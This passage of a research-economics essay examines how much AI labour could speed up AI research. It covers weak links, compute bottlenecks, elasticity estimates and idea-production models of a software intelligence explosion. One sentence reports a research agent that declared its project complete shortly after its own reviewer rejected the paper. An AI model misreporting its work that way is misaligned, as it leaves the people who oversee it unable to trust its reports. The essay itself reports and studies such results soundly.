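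Results are easier to check in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Proofs in ordinary prose still take work to check. OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated mathematics on October 6, 2026, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI.

### Time saved, output and value

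Time saved on a task, output per person and the value of that output are easy to confuse. A researcher whose experiments each take ten hours of coding and ten hours of planning and interpretation completes two in a 40-hour week. If AI cuts the coding to one hour, she codes ten times faster, but each experiment still takes 11 hours, so she completes 3.6 a week, or 1.8 times as many as before. The extra experiments are less promising than the two she was already running. If they are worth half as much on average, the value of her weekly output is only 1.4 times what it was.

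Gains of tenfold, 1.8-fold and 1.4-fold can thus all describe the same researcher. Controlled studies mostly measure time saved on tasks, while the progress multiplier depends on the value of the output. OpenAI says its researchers write more code and run more experiments, but it similarly expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

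Researchers also change how they work when AI speeds up some of their tasks. The researcher in the example might keep spending 20 hours a week on coding, now enough for 20 experiments, and give each one less thought. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 220 hours, which suggests a 5.5-fold gain. That figure is too high, because she would not have run most of those experiments if each had required ten hours of coding. The 1.8-fold figure is too low, because it leaves out the benefit of switching to a better balance of tasks. The true gain is somewhere in between. Economists face the same problem when they measure the cost of living, because shoppers buy more of whatever has become cheap.

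Some projects become worth doing only because of AI. A comparison that teaches the team very little isn't worth a week of coding, but it may be worth an hour. An estimate of AI's speedup based on how researchers used to spend their time leaves out these projects. An estimate based on the number of experiments counts them equally with earlier ones, even though nobody had thought them worth a week's work. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, according to The Rundown AI. The supply of computing power also rose, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

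### Weak links

Economists have studied the same limit for whole economies. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the economy consists of many tasks that replace one another poorly, so the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. The scarcest tasks, which the two economists call weak links, then hold back total output. If machines became infinitely good at some of the tasks and nothing else changed, output would grow by this factor:

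*gain = (1 ÷ (1 − c))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

Here *c* is the share of all costs that went to those tasks, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software work would raise output by about 2%. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive machines doing the work of a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth.

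A research team could expect larger gains than these, because the calculation keeps the amount of all other work fixed. In a laboratory, people who no longer write code can do more of the remaining tasks. If a team hands a third of its work to infinitely fast AI and spreads the freed time over the rest, it does 1.5 times as much of everything else, and the gain rises from about 1.2-fold to 1.8-fold. Amdahl's law gives 1.5-fold for the same case because it assumes that every project needs the tasks in fixed proportions. Weak links limit the team less than they limit the economy in Jones and Tonetti's example, but the team's output still less than doubles.

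Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if machines had improved just as fast at the tasks they already did. In Amdahl's law terms, raising *f* mattered much more than raising *s*. The estimate depends on a rough measure of how many tasks machines took over each year, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT. If the true rate was half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The exact share of growth is therefore uncertain, but the weak-link argument does not depend on it.

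Their forecasts follow the same logic. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as those in the computer industry, and could eventually do every task, growth would become explosive only around 2060, when the last weak links disappeared. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, infinitely good machines for the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, and growth would later slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%. Jones (2026) applies the idea to research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, pointing out that computers calculate very fast but people must still decide which hypothesis to test.

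In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat such a bottleneck as a problem to work on, and ask whether drug testing could become faster too.

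AI research has fewer dependencies of this kind. A new drug needs patients, doctors and a regulator's approval, but a company can try a new training method on a small model within days, using its own staff and chips. If the method succeeds, the people who decide whether to use it are at the same company. Slow institutions therefore seem a weaker objection to fast AI research than to fast economic growth. Researchers' judgement and the supply of chips for experiments are still weak links.

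Others accept the idea of weak links but expect them to disappear sooner. In its fastest scenario, *Past Automation and Future A.I* has growth reaching 13% by 2040, while *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier. *On Jaggedness* argues that companies can also redesign work to suit AI by breaking messy jobs into steps that AI does reliably. A laboratory might replace one open-ended project with a thousand short experiments that each produce a score. AI could then do a larger share of the research without better judgement, though the laboratory would need enough chips to run the experiments.

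### Checkable and open-ended tasks

How long people keep doing part of the research depends largely on whether their tasks can be checked automatically. An agent trying to speed up a program can change the code, time it and try again hundreds of times. Companies can also use those times as a score to train the next model. No such score exists for choosing a promising question, deciding what evidence would settle it or noticing that an approach has failed.

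Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts at several checkable research problems, including training small language models. The results from 2026 on open-ended work are much weaker. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a test in which nine leading agents wrote 135 follow-up studies to existing scientific papers, and none met all three of the test's conditions.

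Kapoor and Narayanan helped run the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so its results are not independent support for the pair's view. The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred the approach they would have taken themselves. A poor set-up for the agents could also have caused the failures, but nearly all of them recurred in a repeat of one project with a different model and OpenAI's own agent software.

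Writing a good conference paper is also a different goal from building a better model. The graders marked the agents down for dense writing and a weak case for their work's importance, which would matter less to a company that only wants its next model to learn faster. Such a company can check much of what it needs by measuring how well a model predicts text or how much computing power it takes to reach a given test score. On this view, AI could speed up progress a great deal without ever writing a good paper. InnovationEval is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Its agents had a clear score to improve but achieved at most 15% of what the human technique did, so having a score was not enough for them to find an equally good idea.

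AI is also improving at less tidy work. The rise from 13% to 35% on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks, which came from the company's own research, took seven months. Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" and say that recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents running on models that are already several releases old. When they published their results in August, they planned to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.

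## Whether a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the gain

Even if AI could do every research task that people do now, a laboratory would still need chips to test its ideas. Nobody can reliably predict whether a new training method will improve a model, so researchers train models with and without it and compare the results. Each test takes computing power and time. If chips for experiments are scarce, a thousand extra researchers may mostly add to the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

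### How laboratories divide their research compute

A laboratory that adds AI workers needs chips to run them, often chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started at 1% or less. The announcement does not give the current share, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found no data on what any laboratory spends on inference for research.

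Experiments have used far more computing power than the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. It also relies on a guess that OpenAI spread its research compute costs over two years in its accounts.

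Denain and Wu made the same comparison for two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026).

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share used for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
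| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining spending pays for tests of ideas, but also for generating artificial training data and for training models that the companies never release. It also overstates how much computing experiments do, because chips sit idle more often during experimental work (between experiments, after failed jobs and during debugging) than during a final training run.

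Even a rich laboratory can afford few large experiments. With the other $4.5 billion, OpenAI could have repeated that year's final training runs only about nine times. With experiments a hundredth of the size, it could have done about 900 for each final run. How much a laboratory can learn therefore depends heavily on how small an experiment can be and still give the right answer.

Forecasters have expected experiments to keep their large share of compute even after AI takes over the research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projects that the leading company will use 5% to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

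### How much extra labour adds when chips are fixed

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a *constant-elasticity production function*. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

*F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ*

*F* is the total research input, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is labour, whether human or AI. The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, and *r* is only shorthand. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ)*.

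Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1, so *F* is also 1. Labour then grows 100-fold while experiment compute stays the same. The table shows the resulting research input when the weights are equal and when compute has two thirds of the weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Equal weights | Compute has two thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 30 | 16 |

At an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the hundredfold increase in labour does not quite double the research input, and no amount of labour could more than double it. At an elasticity of 1 or more, the research input can grow without limit as labour increases.

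The second column of results may be closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute takes up 59% to 75% of a leading laboratory's research spending. If the laboratory spends its money well, each input's share of the budget is a good estimate of that input's weight.

The table also leaves out the chips the AI workers need. Suppose a laboratory can multiply its labour by 10 if it moves a tenth of its experiment chips to AI workers, and by 50 if it moves half of them. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, moving a tenth raises the research input from 1 to 1.65, but moving half lowers it to 0.99. At an elasticity of 1, the same two choices raise it to 3 and 5. A laboratory limited by its experiments would therefore do best with relatively few AI workers, even if it could run many more.

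Compute for experiments is growing too. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. For 2026, the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds, roughly triple its 2025 budget (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*).

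The ceiling rises in proportion to experiment compute, so doubling the chips would raise it from 2 to 4 in the first case. If the elasticity is below 1, a very large increase in AI labour would therefore raise the level of the research input but not its long-run growth rate, which would match that of experiment compute. If the elasticity is above 1, fast growth in AI labour would keep the research input growing faster than experiment compute.

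### What past spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how laboratories responded to changing prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute and a laboratory then uses twice as much compute per employee, the elasticity is 1. If it uses more than twice as much, the elasticity is above 1, which means compute replaces labour easily.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Staff numbers came from the data company PitchBook. Wages came from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute was the rental price of the chips that each company probably had at the time.

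The first equation uses total research compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, when relative wages double, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. AI labour could then speed up research enormously on the chips that laboratories already have.

The second equation replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. If research compute grows tenfold but the largest model also needs ten times as much compute, this number does not change. The equation gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

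The two answers differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment of their size became more expensive. Compute also took a growing share of spending. Judged by the price of computing, companies seemed to be switching to the cheaper input, as they would if it could replace staff. Judged by the price of a large experiment, they were spending a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, presumably because staff could not replace it.

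The data cannot settle which equation is right, and the estimate of −0.10 is especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a media report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second equation already controls for training compute. With research compute assumed to be a fixed share of training compute, the estimated elasticity depends only on how staff numbers moved with wages and chip prices, not on how experiments changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio varied.

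The first estimate is not robust either. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated another way. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so it implies a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The second equation is right only if researchers have to test ideas at close to full size. That depends on whether an improvement found in a small model works equally well in a large one.

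Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that earlier research had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and they estimated from other research that the rest cut it by less than another factor of ten. The total gain in small models was therefore less than 100-fold.

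Most of the remaining gain seems to come from improvements that matter more in larger models. Before 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text in order and carries a summary forward. Today's models use the transformer, which can look back at all the earlier text directly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extend this trend to the compute used in 2023 and estimate a 352-fold gain from the switch. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings in efficiency that they could explain.

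This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The analysis also stops in 2023, so it leaves out later gains from training models to reason. Still, when Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference between the two designs by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

If future improvements also depend on scale, AI workers with a fixed stock of chips would face a second limit, because they could invent a better algorithm but have no training run large enough to benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it to 1,000 adds nothing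 more until the laboratory gets more chips.

They also suggest a less restrictive explanation for the pattern. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models and looking for methods to suit them. With a fixed supply of chips, laboratories might look for and find different improvements.

The two big changes in the study by Gundlach and colleagues also show that small experiments can identify a much better design but can miss a mistake that grows with scale. The transformer was already far ahead of the LSTM in small models, so a laboratory limited to small experiments would still have chosen it, although it would have underestimated the benefit. The other change corrected the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 version of the rule put too much of any extra compute into larger models and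 too little into more data, partly because the researchers had tested it on small models. At those sizes, it worked about as well as the corrected rule of 2022, and the harm appeared only in larger models.

### The dispute over a hard limit

The best-known numerical argument for a limit comes from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). It uses an elasticity of 0.7, which economists had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, runaway improvement in AI software on fixed hardware would stall before efficiency rose tenfold.

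Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With equal weights, he calculates, an elasticity of about 0.7 means that unlimited AI labour could make software progress at most six times faster. The range of economic estimates he had heard of would put the maximum between 2 and 100 times. Davidson thinks that a maximum below 10 is implausible, because abundant AI labour could do several things that a factory's workers cannot:

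- run smaller experiments and predict from them how a large model would behave;
- think harder about which experiments to run, and design them better;
- stop experiments early once they look unpromising;
- make every part of the software run faster, so that the same chips complete more experiments.

Denain and Wu list failed jobs, debugging and waiting among the reasons that experiments use chips poorly, so AI that wrote code with fewer bugs would leave more computing time for useful tests. But if chips do useful work half the time, perfect scheduling and code can at most double the number of experiments. AI can also add waste, as Claude Fable 5 did when it repeated nearly identical runs in the InnovationEval test.

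Predicting from small experiments could save much more computing power. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is as informative as a full-size one, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a term for this in their second equation and treat it as constant, which is reasonable for past data. Davidson in effect argues that AI researchers would raise it. The mistaken 2020 rule shows that prediction from small models can go wrong, but better researchers might have avoided some of the errors behind it.

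In the Forethought note, Davidson also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute experiments need. If a model of a given ability needs half the compute to train, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level of ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that a fixed stock of chips allows a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that over the previous ten years the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

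That reply is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right. When an improvement matters more at larger scale, measured efficiency keeps rising as companies train larger models, even if nobody discovers anything new. Much of the steady progress of those ten years could have come from using the transformer in ever larger models. That progress would then be weak evidence of how well research went with fewer large experiments.

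Some of Davidson's other objections are to using manufacturing data at all. The manufacturing studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while AI labour could grow by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. And over longer periods, companies reorganise production around whatever has become abundant, which raises the elasticity. Davidson suggests that AI researchers could reorganise their own work within days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, though most of them don't show what the right figure is.

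Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. He bases it largely on his judgement of how fast progress could become, which is close to the question in dispute. He concludes that a shortage of compute would make little difference in the early stages, while labour grows up to a thousandfold. The formula with equal weights suggests that it could matter somewhat more. With a thousand times the labour, the research input rises 32-fold at an elasticity of 1 but only 10-fold at 0.83. Research would speed up greatly in both cases, but the threefold gap between the forecasts is large.

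Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite limits on compute, AI could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI tend to be more sceptical. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* puts much more weight on shortages of experiment compute and real-world data, and expresses doubt that self-improving software alone could suddenly make AI's impact on the world grow ten times faster.

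Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, show that limited compute can slow research even when it puts no ceiling on what more labour can achieve. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1 and compute has two thirds of the weight, a 1% increase in labour raises the research input by only a third of 1%. The returns to research from labour alone are then a third of what they would be if labour were the only input. Ho and Whitfill also doubt that any number of researchers could compress years of progress into minutes, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. But they consider the existing data and models too poor to settle whether compute is a bottleneck, and call for experiments instead.

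### Tests from 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to directly testing Davidson's claim about better experiments. It set eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful requests, and allowed 40 hours on one H100 chip for each attempt. The model under test only chose the experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI, the same in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard for comparison.

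Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3 times the experiment compute efficiency of the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Where the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a given result, the model typically needed about 17. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

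This is good evidence that better judgement can replace some experiment compute. But when models chose how much of the chip time to use, the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Models became much faster at matching the experts' results but did not surpass them by much more. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback that fit on one chip, so we cannot tell from their test whether the same judgement would help with experiments whose results change at larger scale. The 40 hours also exclude the computing the model used to think, which in a laboratory might come from the same chips as the experiments.

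*AIRA_2* (2026) measured how well a team of research agents performed with different numbers of chip-hours. In its fitted curve, performance rises with the logarithm of both the number of agents working in parallel and the time they have, so ten times the compute brings much less than ten times the performance. The best way to use twice the compute was to run about 1.4 times as many agents for about 1.4 times as long.

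In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), attempts that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, even when the agent and the model were the same (rank correlation 0.55 across 312 attempts). This does not show that more compute caused the better scores, because an agent whose search is going well may continue for longer. Some agents also fail to use the resources they have. More chips would not have helped one of the two agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

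Estimating the elasticity requires varying labour and experiment compute separately inside a leading laboratory, and none of these studies does that. *RSIGym* (2026) provides a test environment in which researchers can change an agent's budget and hold everything else constant, but that budget covers generating data, training and evaluation together. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

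The survey would be cheap, but its answers might reveal little about the elasticity. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the labour raises the research input 1.33-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41-fold at 1 and 1.46-fold at 2. No manager could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. Increasing the labour a hundredfold gives clearly different results of 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold. A laboratory could never have hired 100 times as many people for a trial, but it could give one team 100 times as much AI labour as another while giving both the same number of chips for experiments.

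## How a faster-growing research input would change the path of AI progress

AI labour can raise the research input even when chips for experiments are scarce, but the input grows more slowly than the labour does. How much sooner better AI arrives depends on how research turns into better software. Economists' standard equation for this relationship shows how long a burst of extra research would keep progress above its old pace, and under what conditions better software would supply enough new AI labour for progress to keep speeding up by itself.

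### The idea-production equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how research raises a country's productivity. Researchers have since applied it to computer hardware, farming, medicine and software:

*g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)*

Here *A* is software efficiency, *g* is its growth rate and *R* is the research input. The constant *δ* sets how productive research is overall.

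The exponent *λ* measures how much doing more research at the same time speeds up progress. If *λ* is 1, doubling the research input doubles the growth rate. *λ* is usually lower, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the research input.

The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If *β* is 0.5, the same research input produces half the growth rate once software is four times as efficient. Ord (2026) calls this effect "fishing out" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

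Growth stays constant only if the extra research exactly makes up for the harder ideas. *R^λ* grows at *λ* times the growth rate of *R*, while *A^β* grows at *β* times *g*. Setting these equal gives the steady growth rate:

*g = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R*

The ratio *λ/β* measures the returns to research. If it is 1, a research input that doubles every year eventually produces software efficiency that doubles every year. If the research input stops growing, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

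### A gradual bend or a sudden jump

Suppose *λ* and *β* are both 0.5, and research input and software efficiency have both been doubling every year. Research input could then break from its trend by starting to quadruple every year, or by rising tenfold overnight and then going back to doubling. The table shows how many times more efficient software becomes in each of the next five years.

| Year | Old trend | Research input quadruples every year | Research input rises tenfold once |
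|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0× | 2.3× | 5.3× |
| 2 | 2.0× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 3 | 2.0× | 3.2× | 2.7× |
| 4 | 2.0× | 3.6× | 2.4× |
| 5 | 2.0× | 3.8× | 2.2× |
| All five years | 32× | 272× | 247× |

Faster growth in the research input raises AI progress above its old trend gradually. After a year, software is only about 12% ahead of that trend, because the research input has just begun to diverge from its own old path. Current measurements could easily miss a gap of that size. Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, or growth of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

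The overnight rise multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by 10^λ, or about 3.2, so its doubling time drops from 12 months to less than four. The growth rate then falls back to normal, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner while the research input grows no faster than before. Software efficiency ends up ten times as high as on the old path, a lead of a little over three years.

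After five years, the path that bends gradually and the path that jumps have reached nearly the same level, but growth is speeding up on the first and slowing down on the second. Extrapolating from the first year alone would badly underestimate the gradual path and overestimate the one that jumps.

The size of the jump depends on *λ* alone. If *λ* and *β* were both 1, the returns to research would still be 1, but the tenfold rise would initially make software efficiency double about every five weeks. The returns to research are therefore not enough to predict how sharply progress would respond to a sudden supply of AI labour.

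### When better software supplies more labour

So far the research input has grown at a rate set from outside. But if AI labour does the research, better software also raises the research input, because each chip can then supply more labour. Ord works out the extreme case, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and nothing else limits it. The amount of labour is then proportional to *A*, so *A* can take the place of *R* in the equation:

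*g is proportional to A^(λ − β)*

With no new chips or staff, growth speeds up as software improves if the returns to research (*λ*/*β*) are above 1, and fades if they are below 1.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, with two papers containing enough ideas to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two researchers need three months for the second and four researchers need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

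If each doubling of efficiency requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then 1.125 months. If this pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. The returns to research are about 0.6 in the fading case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. Forethought considers a scenario in which the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. With returns of 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before, and efficiency would become infinite in less than three months. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field literally expects this. The equation would stop describing reality before then, perhaps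 after an enormous gain.

In practice, AI does only part of the research. Let *e* be the percentage by which the research input rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. Progress then feeds on itself when:

*(λ ÷ β) × e > 1*

The left-hand side is the strength of the feedback loop. In Ord's extreme case, *e* is 1. If AI supplies a tenth of all research labour, 1% more AI labour adds only 0.1% to the total, so *e* is at most 0.1 and the returns to research would have to exceed 10. As AI takes over more of the work, *e* rises, so a loop that is far too weak today could become strong enough later even if ideas stay just as hard to find.

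### How scarce chips weaken the loop

Needing chips for experiments also lowers *e*. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, then 1% more labour raises the research input by 0.5%, and the returns to research must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If compute has two thirds of the weight, the returns must exceed 3.

With an elasticity below 1, *e* also falls as AI labour grows, so any acceleration eventually stops. Suppose the returns to research are 3 and the weights are equal. At an elasticity of 0.5, the acceleration would end once AI labour had doubled. At 0.83, the lower end of Davidson's best guess, it would last until AI labour had grown about 30-fold. Growth would still be fast at that point, but would then start to slow.

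These calculations assume that better software adds to labour but not to the number of useful experiments. If Davidson is right that it adds to both, and both grow in proportion to software efficiency, then the research input also grows in that proportion and *e* returns to 1 whatever the elasticity. Estimating the elasticity alone would therefore not settle the dispute about compute.

A company that makes better AI can also earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, the strengths of such feedback loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 and a revenue loop with a strength of 0.4 would accelerate together, even though each would fade on its own. The revenue loop is slower because chips and data centres take time to build.

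### Estimates from other kinds of research

The simplest way to estimate the returns to research is to divide the output's growth rate by the input's. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this shortcut with statistical methods that allow for random variation. The ranges in the table cover the middle 90% of each estimate.

| Field | Measure of research input | Returns to research | Uncertainty |
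|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests of new versions per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
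| Productivity of the American economy | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if research has any effect |

Chess has the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency between 2013 and 2024. The estimate of 0.83 is below 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The shortcut would have given 2.4, by dividing the 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests. An error that large can change a forecast from fading progress to runaway acceleration. Stockfish also improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network, and the statistical model had to allow for such jumps.

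The input in the chess study is the number of tests, which resembles experiment compute more than labour. The result may therefore be better evidence about the value of extra experiments than about the value of extra researchers.

Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for computer vision and for each of the three fields below it. They calculated the figure for SAT solvers from another paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. With so little data, the results depend heavily on the assumptions in the calculation.

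The estimated returns to research also depend on whose work is counted as the input. Someone studying chess programs could count only the people who work on the best programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. A small, new group usually grows faster than the wider field around it, so counting only that group makes the returns look lower.

*λ* and *β* are hard to measure separately from American productivity data because research input and productivity rose together so closely between 1948 and 2014. The 67 years of data let us separate the two exponents only about as well as three unrelated years would. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out statistically that research had no effect on productivity. Most people will find it hard to believe that research had no effect, but they need other evidence to be confident in the estimate.

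The evidence on the size of a jump is weaker still, and in effect nobody has measured it. The chess data give a *λ* of about 0.39, so a tenfold rise in research input would make progress about 2.5 times faster at first. For computer vision, *λ* ranges from 0.29 to 6.0, so the same rise could make progress anywhere from two to a million times faster.

### What the estimates imply for AI

Forethought gives most weight to computer vision among these fields because it is closest to modern AI. It then raises its estimate of the returns to account for two omissions. The computer vision data measure only training efficiency, so they leave out improvements made after training, such as better prompting, fine-tuning (extra training for particular uses) and faster ways to run a finished model. They also leave out new capabilities that can't be expressed as a saving in compute. Forethought guesses that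 correcting for each omission could double the returns, and arrives at a range of about 1 to 4.

This range describes a period when computing power grew quickly. Forethought lowers it to between 0.5 and 2 if chips are held constant, partly because researchers used to find easy improvements each time they reached a new scale, which a fixed stock of chips would not allow. It concludes that a runaway acceleration is "at least decently likely", without being confident either way. The range extends well above and below 1, and Forethought used judgement to decide how far to adjust it up and down.

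The same record of past progress can give very different results depending on how chips are treated. Suppose software efficiency tripled every year while the number of researchers doubled. Dividing the growth rates gives returns of 1.6, enough for a runaway acceleration. But if experiment compute also quadrupled every year and had half the weight in the research input, that input grew 2.8-fold a year and the returns were only about 1.06. If the stock of chips then stays fixed and better software does not reduce the compute each experiment needs, *e* is 0.5 and the loop has a strength of 0.53.

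Cunningham and colleagues count experiment compute as a research input alongside staff. They take an estimate that software efficiency triples every year, and note that staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year too, which puts the returns to research at about 1. They also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole process of making a model, which would raise the returns to 2.1.

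The returns could also be much lower. Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements matter more in larger models. Their results imply that the efficiency of the first stage of training grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If research input triples every year, these rates give returns of 0.8 and 0.4. The lower figure may better indicate what AI could achieve if its training runs stopped growing, unless laboratories then found improvements that work at a fixed scale.

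### A test with current models

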